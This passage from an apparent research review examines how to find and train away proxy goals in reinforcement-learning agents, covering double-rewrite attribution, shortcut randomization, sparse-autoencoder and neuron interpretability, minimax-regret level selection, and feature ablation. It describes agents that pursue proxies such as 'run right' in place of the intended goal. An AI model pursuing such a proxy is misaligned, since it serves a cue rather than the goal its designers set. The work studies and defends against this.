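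RATE rewrites the text twice and leaves the original out of the comparison. Let $R(x, y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$. For an original without the attribute, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0))$$

If the original text has the attribute, the method removes it and then puts it back. Averaging $\delta$ over many texts gives the overall effect.

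An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose that a reward model adds 2 points for positive sentiment and subtracts 1 for typos.

| Text | Sentiment | Typos | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Negative | Yes | −1 |
| Rewrite | Positive | No | 2 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | No | 0 |

The rewrite scores 3 points more than the original, but this difference overstates the effect of sentiment. It scores 2 points more than the second rewrite, and this difference is the correct estimate because neither rewrite has typos.

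Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the attribute's effect. The first assumption is doubtful for some attributes. For example, a model may lengthen an answer to make it more helpful and shorten it to make it less helpful. Length would then change along with helpfulness, and the double rewrite wouldn't cancel its effect. The researchers present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can work.

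RATE is a behavior test, since it measures how an output depends on an attribute. Its precaution of comparing rewritten text with other rewritten text also makes sense for retraining. If a designer varies the tone by mixing original prompts with rewritten ones, the absence of typos could become a new cue for which tone to expect. Using rewritten prompts for both tones would remove that cue.

### Whether removing one shortcut strengthens the next

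An agent may pass the retraining test for one proxy but switch to another. This worry has some support from research on shortcuts in classifiers, where a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere. According to *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that mitigating one shortcut increases a model's dependence on others. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the new shortcut may be an unknown one, which tests for known shortcuts won't detect.

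Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out when this happens in a simple linear classifier. Let $s_c$ be the weight of the feature that the classifier should use, and let $s_j$ be the weight of shortcut $j$. Randomizing a shortcut in training brings its weight to zero. If the intended feature points to the right answer, the classifier is correct whenever

$$M = s_c + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{disagree}} s_j > 0$$

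The sums run over the shortcuts that nobody has randomized, according to whether they agree or disagree with the right answer.

For example, a classifier meant to recognize types of car might also use the background and a nearby object. With invented weights of 2.5 for the car, 3 for the background and 2 for the object, $M$ is as follows.

| What disagrees with the right answer | Nothing randomized | Object randomized | Background randomized |
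| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background only | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Object only | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Background and object | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Randomizing the object makes the classifier fail on pictures where only the background is unusual, which it used to get right. It fails because the object no longer happens to cancel out the background, whose weight is still 3. A researcher could easily mistake these failures for a greater reliance on the background.

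The lowest value in each column rises from −2.5 to −0.5 or 0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst group of pictures never falls as more shortcuts are randomized. It also isn't necessary to find every shortcut. Randomizing the background is enough here because the car's weight of 2.5 exceeds the object's remaining weight of 2.

The column for the original classifier shows that changing only the background or only the object leaves the answer correct, but changing both makes it wrong. Testing one factor at a time can therefore miss a shortcut if one checks only the answer. Alavi recommends also looking at how far each change moves the classifier's score. After randomizing the shortcuts this reveals and retraining, one repeats the search until no change moves the score more than an irrelevant change does. For an agent, the equivalent would be to compare action probabilities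 and to inspect the retrained agent as carefully as the pilot.

In simulations, 99.4% of the changes in accuracy were in the direction the theory predicts. When the shortcuts were randomized in only half of the training inputs, the side effect was much weaker, and just 35% of the predicted declines occurred. This is closer to the case of a designer who moves the coin in a small share of levels. Alavi also found that, with otherwise perfect training data, one example in 1,000 whose edit had changed the true feature but kept the old answer was enough to bring accuracy on the worst group to zero. Penalizing large weights made the classifier more tolerant of such errors.

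These results may not carry over to agents, whose actions influence their own training data. Even for classifiers, *MiMu* (2025) describes the interactions between several shortcuts as unknown. The most relevant evidence from agents, from Brown and Young, is indirect. They trained an agent on one goal, then on a second goal that shared a feature with the first. The agent came to value the second goal's other feature much less than it would have otherwise. So a feature that an agent already values can make it learn to value others less. Removing a strong proxy might let the agent learn a weaker one, as the objection predicts, but it might equally help the agent learn the intended goal.

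No published study appears to have measured an agent's reliance on a second proxy before and after randomizing the first. The experiment wouldn't be difficult. A researcher could train one set of agents in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner and next to a dish, train another set in mazes where the cheese and dish appear together in random places, and then offer both sets a choice between the cheese and the dish.

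## Why some proxies match no environment parameter

Testing a named factor requires a parameter that someone can change, and sometimes there isn't one. The inspector can tell that the pilot is pursuing a proxy, or has found a feature that drives the pilot's actions, but nothing in the environment's code corresponds to it. This can happen for several reasons, which produce different patterns in a sensitivity table.

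| Reason | Example | Likely result in a sensitivity table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proxy is an action | "Move right" | A blank row, or no feature to give a row to |
| One feature mixes several factors | "Coin and end wall" | Entries in several columns |
| Several features share one factor | A maze passage that needs two features | Entries of uneven size in several rows |
| The agent's behavior produces the property | Steps left until the level ends | Entries that would differ for another policy |
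| The factor never varied in training | The coin's place in the level | Entries that fit no clear label |

Some change to the environment may still make an agent that follows such a proxy lose reward, as moving the coin does for an agent that always runs right. But the feature doesn't show what that change is, so the inspector has to work it out from how the game is built.

### Proxies that are actions

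An actor usually turns the activations $h$ of its last hidden layer into a score for each action:

$$\ell_a = w_a \cdot h + b_a$$

It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\ell_a}$. The constant $b_a$ doesn't depend on the image. Suppose a game has nine actions, as CoinRun does, and $b_a$ is 4 points higher for "right" than for the rest. When the activations favor no action, the agent moves right about 87% of the time. This habit comes from the constant, and no feature represents it. Neither ablating features one by one nor a sensitivity table would reveal it.

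The habit could also come from a direction in the activations that is equally strong on every frame. A sparse autoencoder would probably miss this direction too, because its decoder adds a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ to every reconstruction. The training loss penalizes active directions but not this constant, so anything that is always present tends to end up in $b_{\text{dec}}$.

Nobody has shown that the CoinRun actor stores its preference for moving right in either way. But an inspector who finds no suspicious feature should at least count how often the pilot takes each action.

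### Features that mix factors

A sparse autoencoder can merge two factors even when the agent's network represents them separately. Suppose a layer adds a vector $v_C$ to its activations when a coin is in view and $v_W$ when the end wall is, and that both have length 1 and are perpendicular. At the end of every training level the activations contain $v_C + v_W$. The autoencoder's own directions also have length 1, and it could rebuild this sum in two ways:

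| Directions in the dictionary | Strengths needed | Total activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $v_C$ and $v_W$ | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| $(v_C + v_W)/\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 |

One merged direction and two separate directions both give a perfect reconstruction, but the merged direction has less total activity and so a smaller penalty. An autoencoder that instead limits the number of active directions also favors merging, because merging uses one direction rather than two. The standard training objective therefore favors a single feature for things that always occur together, as a proxy and the intended goal do in the pilot's levels.

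There are mathematical guarantees that methods of this kind can recover the true directions. But Costa and Tolooshams (2026) note in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that these guarantees typically assume the features occur independently of one another. A proxy and its goal do not occur independently.

Any method that learns from unlabeled images faces a more general obstacle. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that when images depend on several independent factors, infinitely many other sets of factors would produce the same images equally often. Each of these sets can mix the true factors completely, so that changing one true factor changes all the mixed ones. Without further assumptions, no one can tell from the images alone which set is real.

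The simplest case has two factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which vary independently and follow the same bell curve centered on zero. They could be the coin's position and the wall's height, in suitable units. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These two quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A simulator that drew $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random and calculated the position and height from them would produce the same collection of images. Position and height are the parameters only because the programmer wrote the code that way. The proof also covers distributions without the bell curve's symmetry, such as uniform ones.

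Locatello and colleagues say the task may still be possible in practice despite this, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images whose true factors were known. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they couldn't pick out the good models without the true factors.

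These models learned to generate images, so the figures may not apply to agents. An inspector with a simulator can also get the information missing from images by changing one setting and watching the activations, but only for factors that have a setting.

### Factors that need several features

*Splitting* happens when several narrower features replace a general one, typically in a larger dictionary. "Coin" might become features such as "coin on grass" and "coin on sand". A related problem is *absorption*, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

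The same thing could happen in CoinRun if tall walls also appeared in the middle of levels. The dictionary would need a "wall" feature for those frames, but at the end of the level the merged coin-and-wall feature would still have the smaller penalty, so the "wall" feature would be off there. An inspector who ablated the "wall" feature and saw no change at the end wall could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use the wall.

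More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and those trained on less data often had less absorption. This isn't surprising if the penalty is the cause, since it favors absorption regardless of the amount of data.

A factor can also need two features because of how the network works. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) examines two networks that read a maze as a text list of passages between neighboring squares and write out the path to the target. In one network, each passage had its own feature, while in the other, each passage needed both a specific feature and a fairly general one that all the passages shared. The researchers suspect this is because the networks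 encoded the position of words in the text differently.

Spies and colleagues first looked for these features by comparing mazes with and without a given passage, which is also how a sensitivity table works. This worked for only some passages, because the relevant features changed by different amounts, and adding or removing a passage could also change the solution path, which has its own features. They then trained decision trees to predict whether a passage was present from all the features together, and this identified the right ones.

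They also found it easier to make a network act as if a passage existed, by switching a feature on, than to make it ignore a real passage, by switching the feature off. Researchers who only ablate a feature may therefore underestimate how much it matters.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Chance can affect whether an inspector finds a feature. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features on a small language model, with about 33,000 features each, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each.

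Training more dictionaries helps only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these features weren't just noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its best match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

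Overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries, longer training and the older type of autoencoder that penalizes total activity. Ghosh and colleagues found that when they increased the training data from 5 to 50 million tokens, the share of features that closely matched those of a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens rose from 2% to 29%. The dictionaries trained on less data already reconstructed about as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't show that someone else would find the same features.

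Finding no "corner" feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the mouse doesn't pursue the corner. Fitting a few more dictionaries to the same pilot takes much less work than another training run.

Another interpretation is that the dictionaries find the same regions of activation space but divide them up differently. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in groups of directions that do recur from seed to seed. This would reassure someone who wants to know whether the network represents the end of the level at all. It is less useful for choosing a parameter, because coin, wall and position could be three ways of dividing up the same region.

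### Whether single neurons are cleaner

If the dictionaries cause much of this trouble, inspectors could go back to individual neurons. Researchers had largely given up on them because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in late 2026 several groups argued that this was a mistake.

In October, Cammarata made the argument that drew the most attention, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had earlier devised the edit that partly blinded the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws. The paper counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of one language model, about 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still be counted, and on what is treated as a single thing.

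In this account, most apparent mixtures develop gradually. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's essay, that most neurons in another language model had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had unrelated functions. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, however, because random text seldom contains a close correlate of what the neuron detects.

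In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

Others are unconvinced. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Within one family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron is readable, there are many to interpret. The post also announces a labeling study to test the 90% figure. Jacob Hilton, who led the CoinRun study, has objected that researchers understand less than 0.01%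 of the workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

The neuron findings weaken the case that features are hopelessly mixed. They help less with finding a parameter, because a neuron can have one clear effect without showing which environment factor to randomize. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Its effect is simple, but the situations that activate it are unrelated. A neuron that makes an agent go right could have an equally simple effect, which wouldn't correspond to any environment setting.

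A proxy could also arise when a neuron begins responding to something related to what it first detected. For example, a neuron that starts out detecting coins might come to detect both coins and the walls that always accompany them. Someone auditing it for arbitrary mixtures could reasonably accept it as having one main function and a related extension, but an inspector needs to know whether the agent follows the coins or the walls.

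The CoinRun results suggest that clean units alone don't prevent misleading labels. Most of the directions that Hilton's team labeled were close to a single channel of the network, so that layer was already fairly clean, but the label "Coin" was still misleading. In *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie (2025) found fewer interpretable features in a small Ms. Pac-Man agent than expected from work on language models. The best versions of the agent had 400 to 550 active features, for a network with 512 neurons. DuPlessie asks whether such small agents hardly use superposition, in which case a large dictionary would add little.

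Cammarata also reports that neurons in smaller image models cover coarser concepts. A small model may have one neuron that responds to all cars, while a larger model has neurons for many kinds of car. If the same is true of agents, a pilot agent that is smaller than the final agent may have one feature that mixes factors the final agent separates into several features.

### Properties that the agent's behavior creates

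When Hilton's team trained a CoinRun agent on only 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, which the team took as a sign that the network had memorized how many steps remained. Since the network can't count steps, it had to recognize where it was, and its features focused on background objects that have no effect on play.

"Forty steps left" depends on the level and on how fast this particular agent gets through it, so it is not a setting in the game. If the agent learned a quicker route, the same background object would stand for a different number of steps. The designer can change the backgrounds, and the feature will respond, but calling the feature "background object" leaves out what the network uses the object for.

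The solution path in the maze networks is a similar case. The designer controls the passages and the target, and the network computes the path from them. Each maze has only one path between two squares, so the designer can't change the path without also changing the passages, the target or the starting square.

### Factors that never varied

In its main agent, Hilton's team found readable features mostly in one layer, which detected objects and their positions. CoinRun's generator randomizes these same properties by rearranging a fixed set of objects. Earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorized color patterns, and later ones contained mixtures that the team couldn't decipher. The game has few visual patterns and simple rules, so it offered little variety at these lower and higher levels of abstraction.

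The team proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, which holds that readable features tend to form at a given level of description if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. The reason for "only if" is that a network trained on a few situations can do well by memorizing them, and features that fit only those situations are hard to interpret. The "if" part is less strict, since a feature also has to be useful for the task, but the team expects it to hold very often because lack of variety is usually what prevents networks from generalizing.

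#### The test with 100 to 100,000 levels

To test the hypothesis, the team varied the number of training levels across seven values and trained two agents at each value. Two researchers then judged eight features per agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. They asked whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its attributions made sense. The table gives the share of features that each researcher judged interpretable and the average share of new levels that the two agents completed.

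| Training levels | New levels completed | Agent 1, researcher 1 | Agent 1, researcher 2 | Agent 2, researcher 1 | Agent 2, researcher 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63.0% | 52.5% | 8.75% | 15% | 3.75% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 22.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% | 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 11.25% | 10% | 15% | 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 45% | 26.25% | 23.75% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 90% | 56.25% | 53.75% | 72.5% |
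| 30,000 | 98.8% | 75% | 90% | 90% | 83.75% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 91.25% | 70% | 96.25% | 77.5% |

The two researchers' ratings differed by 17 percentage points on average, and by almost 44 points on one of the agents with 100 levels. Even so, ratings clearly tended to rise with the number of levels. Every agent with at least 10,000 levels was rated higher (53.75% or more) than every agent with 1,000 or fewer (52.5% or less).

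The increase isn't steady, though. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the average readability rating fell from 20% to 14% even though the agents got better at new levels.

Hilton's team calls the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The judging was subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess that an agent had trained on few levels because its critic's estimate rose smoothly. They also stopped judging once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it.

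The scoring rule is also a problem for anyone looking for proxies. The researchers counted an attribution as sensible only if the object ought to matter, so a feature that drew on background objects lost points. But an agent may actually rely on the background, and a feature that clearly shows this is what someone inspecting the agent needs to find. Some features may therefore have been rated low because the agent relied on the wrong things, rather than because the features were hard to interpret.

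An untrained network would have been a useful baseline. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders can all produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Without that baseline, it's hard to know what a rating of 10% or 20% means.

#### Hardest to read where it matters most

If the hypothesis is right, an inspector following the pilot-agent procedure would be looking for clear features where they are least likely to exist. Proxies survive training when some factor hardly varies, and the hypothesis implies that the network is then unlikely to form a readable feature for that factor. Randomizing the factor may make the feature readable, but by then there is less need to read it.

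Part of this is true whether or not the hypothesis holds, because an inspector can't use the pilot's own frames to separate things that always occur together in them. The inspector can separate them by moving the coin and looking at the feature again. But if the hypothesis holds, the feature may still make no sense after the coin is moved. The published agent's coin feature did break up when jbkjr and Langosco moved the coin, but the missing speed squares or the choice of levels for the analysis could explain that.

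Other evidence for this stronger claim is thin. The experiment with 100 to 100,000 levels varied everything about the levels together, whereas a typical proxy involves one factor that stays fixed while the rest of the environment varies. The coin's position in CoinRun was fixed in this way, yet the team still found separate features for coins and long walls in an agent that had only seen coins at the end of a level. The eleven channels that Mini and colleagues found also tracked the cheese all over the maze, although it had stayed in one small region during training, so a little variation was apparently enough in that case.

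Results on randomization in general are mixed. The robot policies with so many memorized features had more general features after more varied training, which fits the hypothesis. But in an earlier analysis of robot controllers, randomized training made their representations more entangled, which is evidence against it. When Hilton's team retrained its CoinRun agent with randomly generated artwork, the feature visualizations did not noticeably change. The team suggested that variety may matter only if the task requires the agent to deal with it.

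The first step in the argument, that variety leads to generalization, has better support. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) reports that in every environment tested, agents did better on new levels as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 10,000. One exception is *Witness* (2026), in which models trained on puzzle games with fixed layouts also improved on unseen layouts of the same games. Neither study examines features.

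There is good evidence that a pilot agent trained on few levels will be hard to interpret, at least in CoinRun. A designer with a level generator can easily avoid this by training the pilot on as many different levels as the full run will use. It is much less certain that holding one factor fixed makes the feature for that factor uninterpretable. To test this, researchers could train two groups of agents on 100,000 levels each, with the coin always at the end for one group and anywhere in the level for the other. Raters who didn't know which group an agent came from could then judge its coin features on the same set of frames.

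## Training against a proxy that has no parameter

When no setting corresponds to a proxy, a designer can add a setting, search for levels that already penalize the proxy, or alter the network. The first two options change what the agent trains on, so they can reduce the reward it gets for following the proxy. Altering the network leaves the levels unchanged. If following the proxy earns the same reward as pursuing the goal in every level, an agent that has lost one proxy can learn another without losing reward.

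### Writing new environment code

Someone who knows what the proxy is can often code the missing parameter in an afternoon, as Langosco and colleagues did for the cheese. A language model can also write the code and propose settings the designer hasn't considered.

*SPADE* (2026) shows how to reward a language model for writing useful environments. A designer model writes an environment $e$ as executable code, together with a hint $h$ of a few sentences. A second model, the agent, attempts the environment with and without the hint, and the designer's reward is the difference between the average scores:

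$$r_D(e) = \bar r_A(e \mid h) - \bar r_A(e)$$

The designer is rewarded only for environments that the agent has not mastered but can solve with the hint. If the agent has mastered an environment, the hint adds nothing, and if the environment is impossible, the agent fails with or without it.

An agent with a proxy goal fits this description well. If a platform-game agent could pick up coins anywhere but ran right out of habit, the hint "the coin may be behind you" would raise its score a lot, so the designer would learn to write such levels. But this requires an agent that can read, which the CoinRun agent can't. Even with language models, hints sometimes misled the smaller ones and lowered their scores. The designer's code also has to define success correctly, since a level that rewards reaching the end would reinforce the proxy.

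### Generating observations that excite a feature

A designer who doesn't know what the proxy is could instead use a program to generate scenes that activate the suspicious feature, then build those scenes into the game. Ordinary feature visualization doesn't work well for this. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) tried it on game-playing agents, using several standard methods to keep the images realistic, but the images were still far from anything the games could display (*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*).

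Their solution is to search only among images that a generator has learned to draw. They record 10,000 frames of the agent's play and train an encoder to compress each frame into a code of about 100 numbers, and a decoder $g$ to rebuild the frame. The training puts extra weight on the parts of the image to which the agent is sensitive, so that a tiny ball in Pong doesn't get lost, and it penalizes rebuilt frames that change the agent's output. They then look for the code $x$ that minimizes

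$$E(x) = T\big(\pi(g(x))\big) + \alpha R(x)$$

where $T$ is low when the agent $\pi$ produces the output of interest, and $R$ keeps the code close to those of real frames. Here $\alpha$ is just a weight. Rupprecht and colleagues aimed at outputs such as a high value for one action, but $T$ could equally be the negative of an internal feature's strength.

This is how researchers discovered the Seaquest agent's trouble with its oxygen meter. Low-oxygen frames appeared no matter which action the researchers maximized, although surfacing was the only sensible action in those frames.

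A driving experiment went further and identified how carefully pedestrians cross as an environment factor to vary. Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent among pedestrians who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated scenes in which the agent expected little future reward. The scenes contained traffic lights and other cars but nobody about to be hit. When the researchers put the agent among pedestrians who crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over. However, they had built both environments to see whether the method would reveal this problem, so they knew what to look for. The lack of endangered pedestrians in the generated scenes may also not reflect what the agent had learned, because the generator had learned from careful pedestrians and might have been unable to draw a person in front of the car.

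The same difficulty affects any search for a proxy. Of the generated driving scenes, 73% differed from their nearest training frames in more than a fifth of their pixels, but a new scene isn't necessarily possible. A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level and half a buzzsaw floating in the sky are both new, but only the coin is possible, since a small change to the code would produce it. A large $\alpha$ keeps the search near the generator's training frames, in which coin and wall appear together, while a small $\alpha$ lets it drift toward images that no state of the game would produce. $E(x)$ doesn't distinguish useful new scenes from impossible ones, so someone has to try rebuilding the scene in the game.

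An easy way to check the generator is to let the agent play from rebuilt frames instead of real ones. The agent's score stayed at 14 in Pong but fell from 64 to 31 in Q\*bert, so the rebuilt Q\*bert frames must have lost something the agent uses.

Single images are also a poor way to study agents with memory. In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a set of slides presented by Lee Sharkey, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues point out that such agents coordinate actions over time and may use the environment itself as a memory. They train a differentiable generator of whole sequences of the agent and its surroundings, so that they can adjust a sequence gradually toward a target. The target can be a high critic estimate, an estimate that rises from the first half to the second, a particular series of actions, or the activation of one hidden neuron. Such a sequence could reveal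 a proxy such as "keep going right", which no single frame can show. But it doesn't come with a trustworthy reward. If the generator was trained only on levels with the coin at the end, its training data can't establish whether reaching an end without a coin should be rewarded.

### Selecting levels where the feature and the reward come apart

Selection avoids impossible scenes because every candidate is a real level. The designer runs the pilot through many levels and keeps those in which the proxy feature is strong when the episode ends but the agent has earned no reward. The designer doesn't have to name the feature or find a parameter for it.

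The generator must sometimes produce such levels. Suppose one CoinRun level in 1,000 had its coin away from the end. Collecting 2,000 of them, enough for the 2% share that helped in Langosco and colleagues' experiments, would take 2 million levels of play. At 100 steps each, that is 200 million steps, as many as Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to train each of their agents in the cheese-in-the-corner maze.

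The rule also selects levels it shouldn't. A mouse that reaches the corner while the cheese is walled off satisfies both conditions, and so does any agent that fails for an unrelated reason after the feature activates. Using regret, which is the best achievable reward minus the agent's reward, removes the impossible levels. Regret doesn't depend on the feature, so methods based on it show how far a designer can get without looking inside the network.

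#### The minimax-regret experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimizing worst-case regret prevents goal misgeneralization. If the policy can see everything relevant about a level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any level, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on average in deployment, however common the distinguishing levels are. A proxy-seeking policy can lose very little on average in training, but its worst-case regret is large.

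Real algorithms only approximate this. The researchers tested two, each of which keeps a buffer of 4,096 high-regret levels and trains the agent on them. Prioritized level replay can only reuse levels that the generator has already produced. ACCEL also makes 12 small random edits to levels and keeps the edited versions with high regret. Each algorithm took the best achievable reward to be either the highest reward the agent had ever earned in the level or the exact value computed by a program that solved the maze.

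| Maze and proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary randomization needed | Result with regret-based training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese, usually in the corner (proxy: the corner) | About 10% | Every method succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese, usually on a dish (proxy: the dish) | About 1% | Succeeded at shares where ordinary randomization failed |
| Keys and chests (proxy: collecting keys) | About 10% | Better with exact regret; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary randomization |

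ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes down to the lowest share tested, 0.001%. The failure with keys and chests came from errors in estimating regret. In levels with few chests, an agent seldom earns a high reward by luck, so the best reward on record was too low. The algorithm therefore underestimated the regret and passed over levels it should have chosen.

More training with plain randomization is not a substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish maze, 1.5 billion steps of it didn't achieve what most regret-based methods did in 200 million. Picking the levels on which the agent scores worst isn't enough either. When the researchers tried that in the corner maze, levels with unreachable cheese usually made up about 80% of the buffer, and the agents failed even in ordinary levels.

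The dish results depend on an unusual input, which showed the agent the dish in six identical layers and the cheese in one, to make the dish easier to learn. With one layer each, even plain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. When the researchers tested single agents with the cheese in each of 122 positions, some still had blind spots.

Exact regret is rarely available outside small mazes. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) calls it intractable for many complex tasks and proposes an approximation, Maximised Negative Advantage, that improved every regret-based method it was tried with. *SPADE* also approximates regret, using an agent given hints in place of the best possible agent.

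Regret has the strongest evidence of the options that change the levels, and it needs no inspector. Looking at features might still make the search faster. If distinguishing levels are so rare that a random search seldom finds them, a feature could direct the edits toward the right part of the level, though no one seems to have tested this.

### Learning two rewards that disagree

Another approach needs levels where the proxy and the goal diverge, but it doesn't need rewards for those levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) note in *CoinRun* that "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" explain the training rewards equally well. Their algorithm, ACE, therefore learns two reward functions that agree in the original levels and differ in new ones.

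ACE is proprietary, so the paper doesn't give its details, but it describes a published relative called DivDis, which trains one network with several outputs. For two outputs $R_0$ and $R_1$, this amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(R_0) + \mathcal{L}(R_1) + \lambda\, I(R_0; R_1)$$

The first two terms measure errors on the labeled training data. The last is the mutual information between the two outputs on unlabeled data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. Keeping it small requires the outputs to rely on different cues.

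The CoinRun agent first trained with the coin at the end of each level. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward. ACE produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to the coin and the other to the right-hand end of the level. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each and chose the coin. The agent then trained on the chosen reward for 100,000 steps. Armstrong and colleagues tested it and three other agents on 50,000 new levels.

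| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice among three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent barely beat one that moved right at random, and probably only because it was better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The paper doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward in such levels, so it's unclear how many of those misses are due to the learned reward.

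The pair of images may be the most useful product for an inspector, because choosing between a picture of a coin and a picture of an end wall is much easier than labeling a feature. But somebody had already moved the coins in the 50 levels. If every available level had the coin at the end, the two rewards would not differ on any of them.

### Deleting features that a person judges irrelevant

The most developed way to act on the network itself comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They call it SHIFT, and it works on a trained classifier:

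1. Find the sparse-autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person read the evidence for each one and decide whether it should matter for the task.
3. Ablate the features that shouldn't.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the original data.

In Marks and colleagues' test, a classifier had to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They judged 55 of the 67 most important features irrelevant, such as one that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set. In the table, a gender accuracy near 50% means its answers no longer follow gender.

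| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The person's judgments were about as good as an automatic method that used the balanced data to find the 55 features most responsible for gender. Almost no individual neurons, unlike features, were interpretable enough to judge.

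This is impressive because no example in the training data separated the proxy from the goal. But *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* got the same result more easily, by deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a new classifier on the edited text. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group when it read from an earlier layer than Marks and colleagues had used, and 86.5% overall at their original layer. So the proxy did have a parameter, which was whether the text contains gendered words. The post concludes that the task was too easy to validate SHIFT, not that the method is bad, and it mentions follow-ups with promising results on more complex data, including one by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025.

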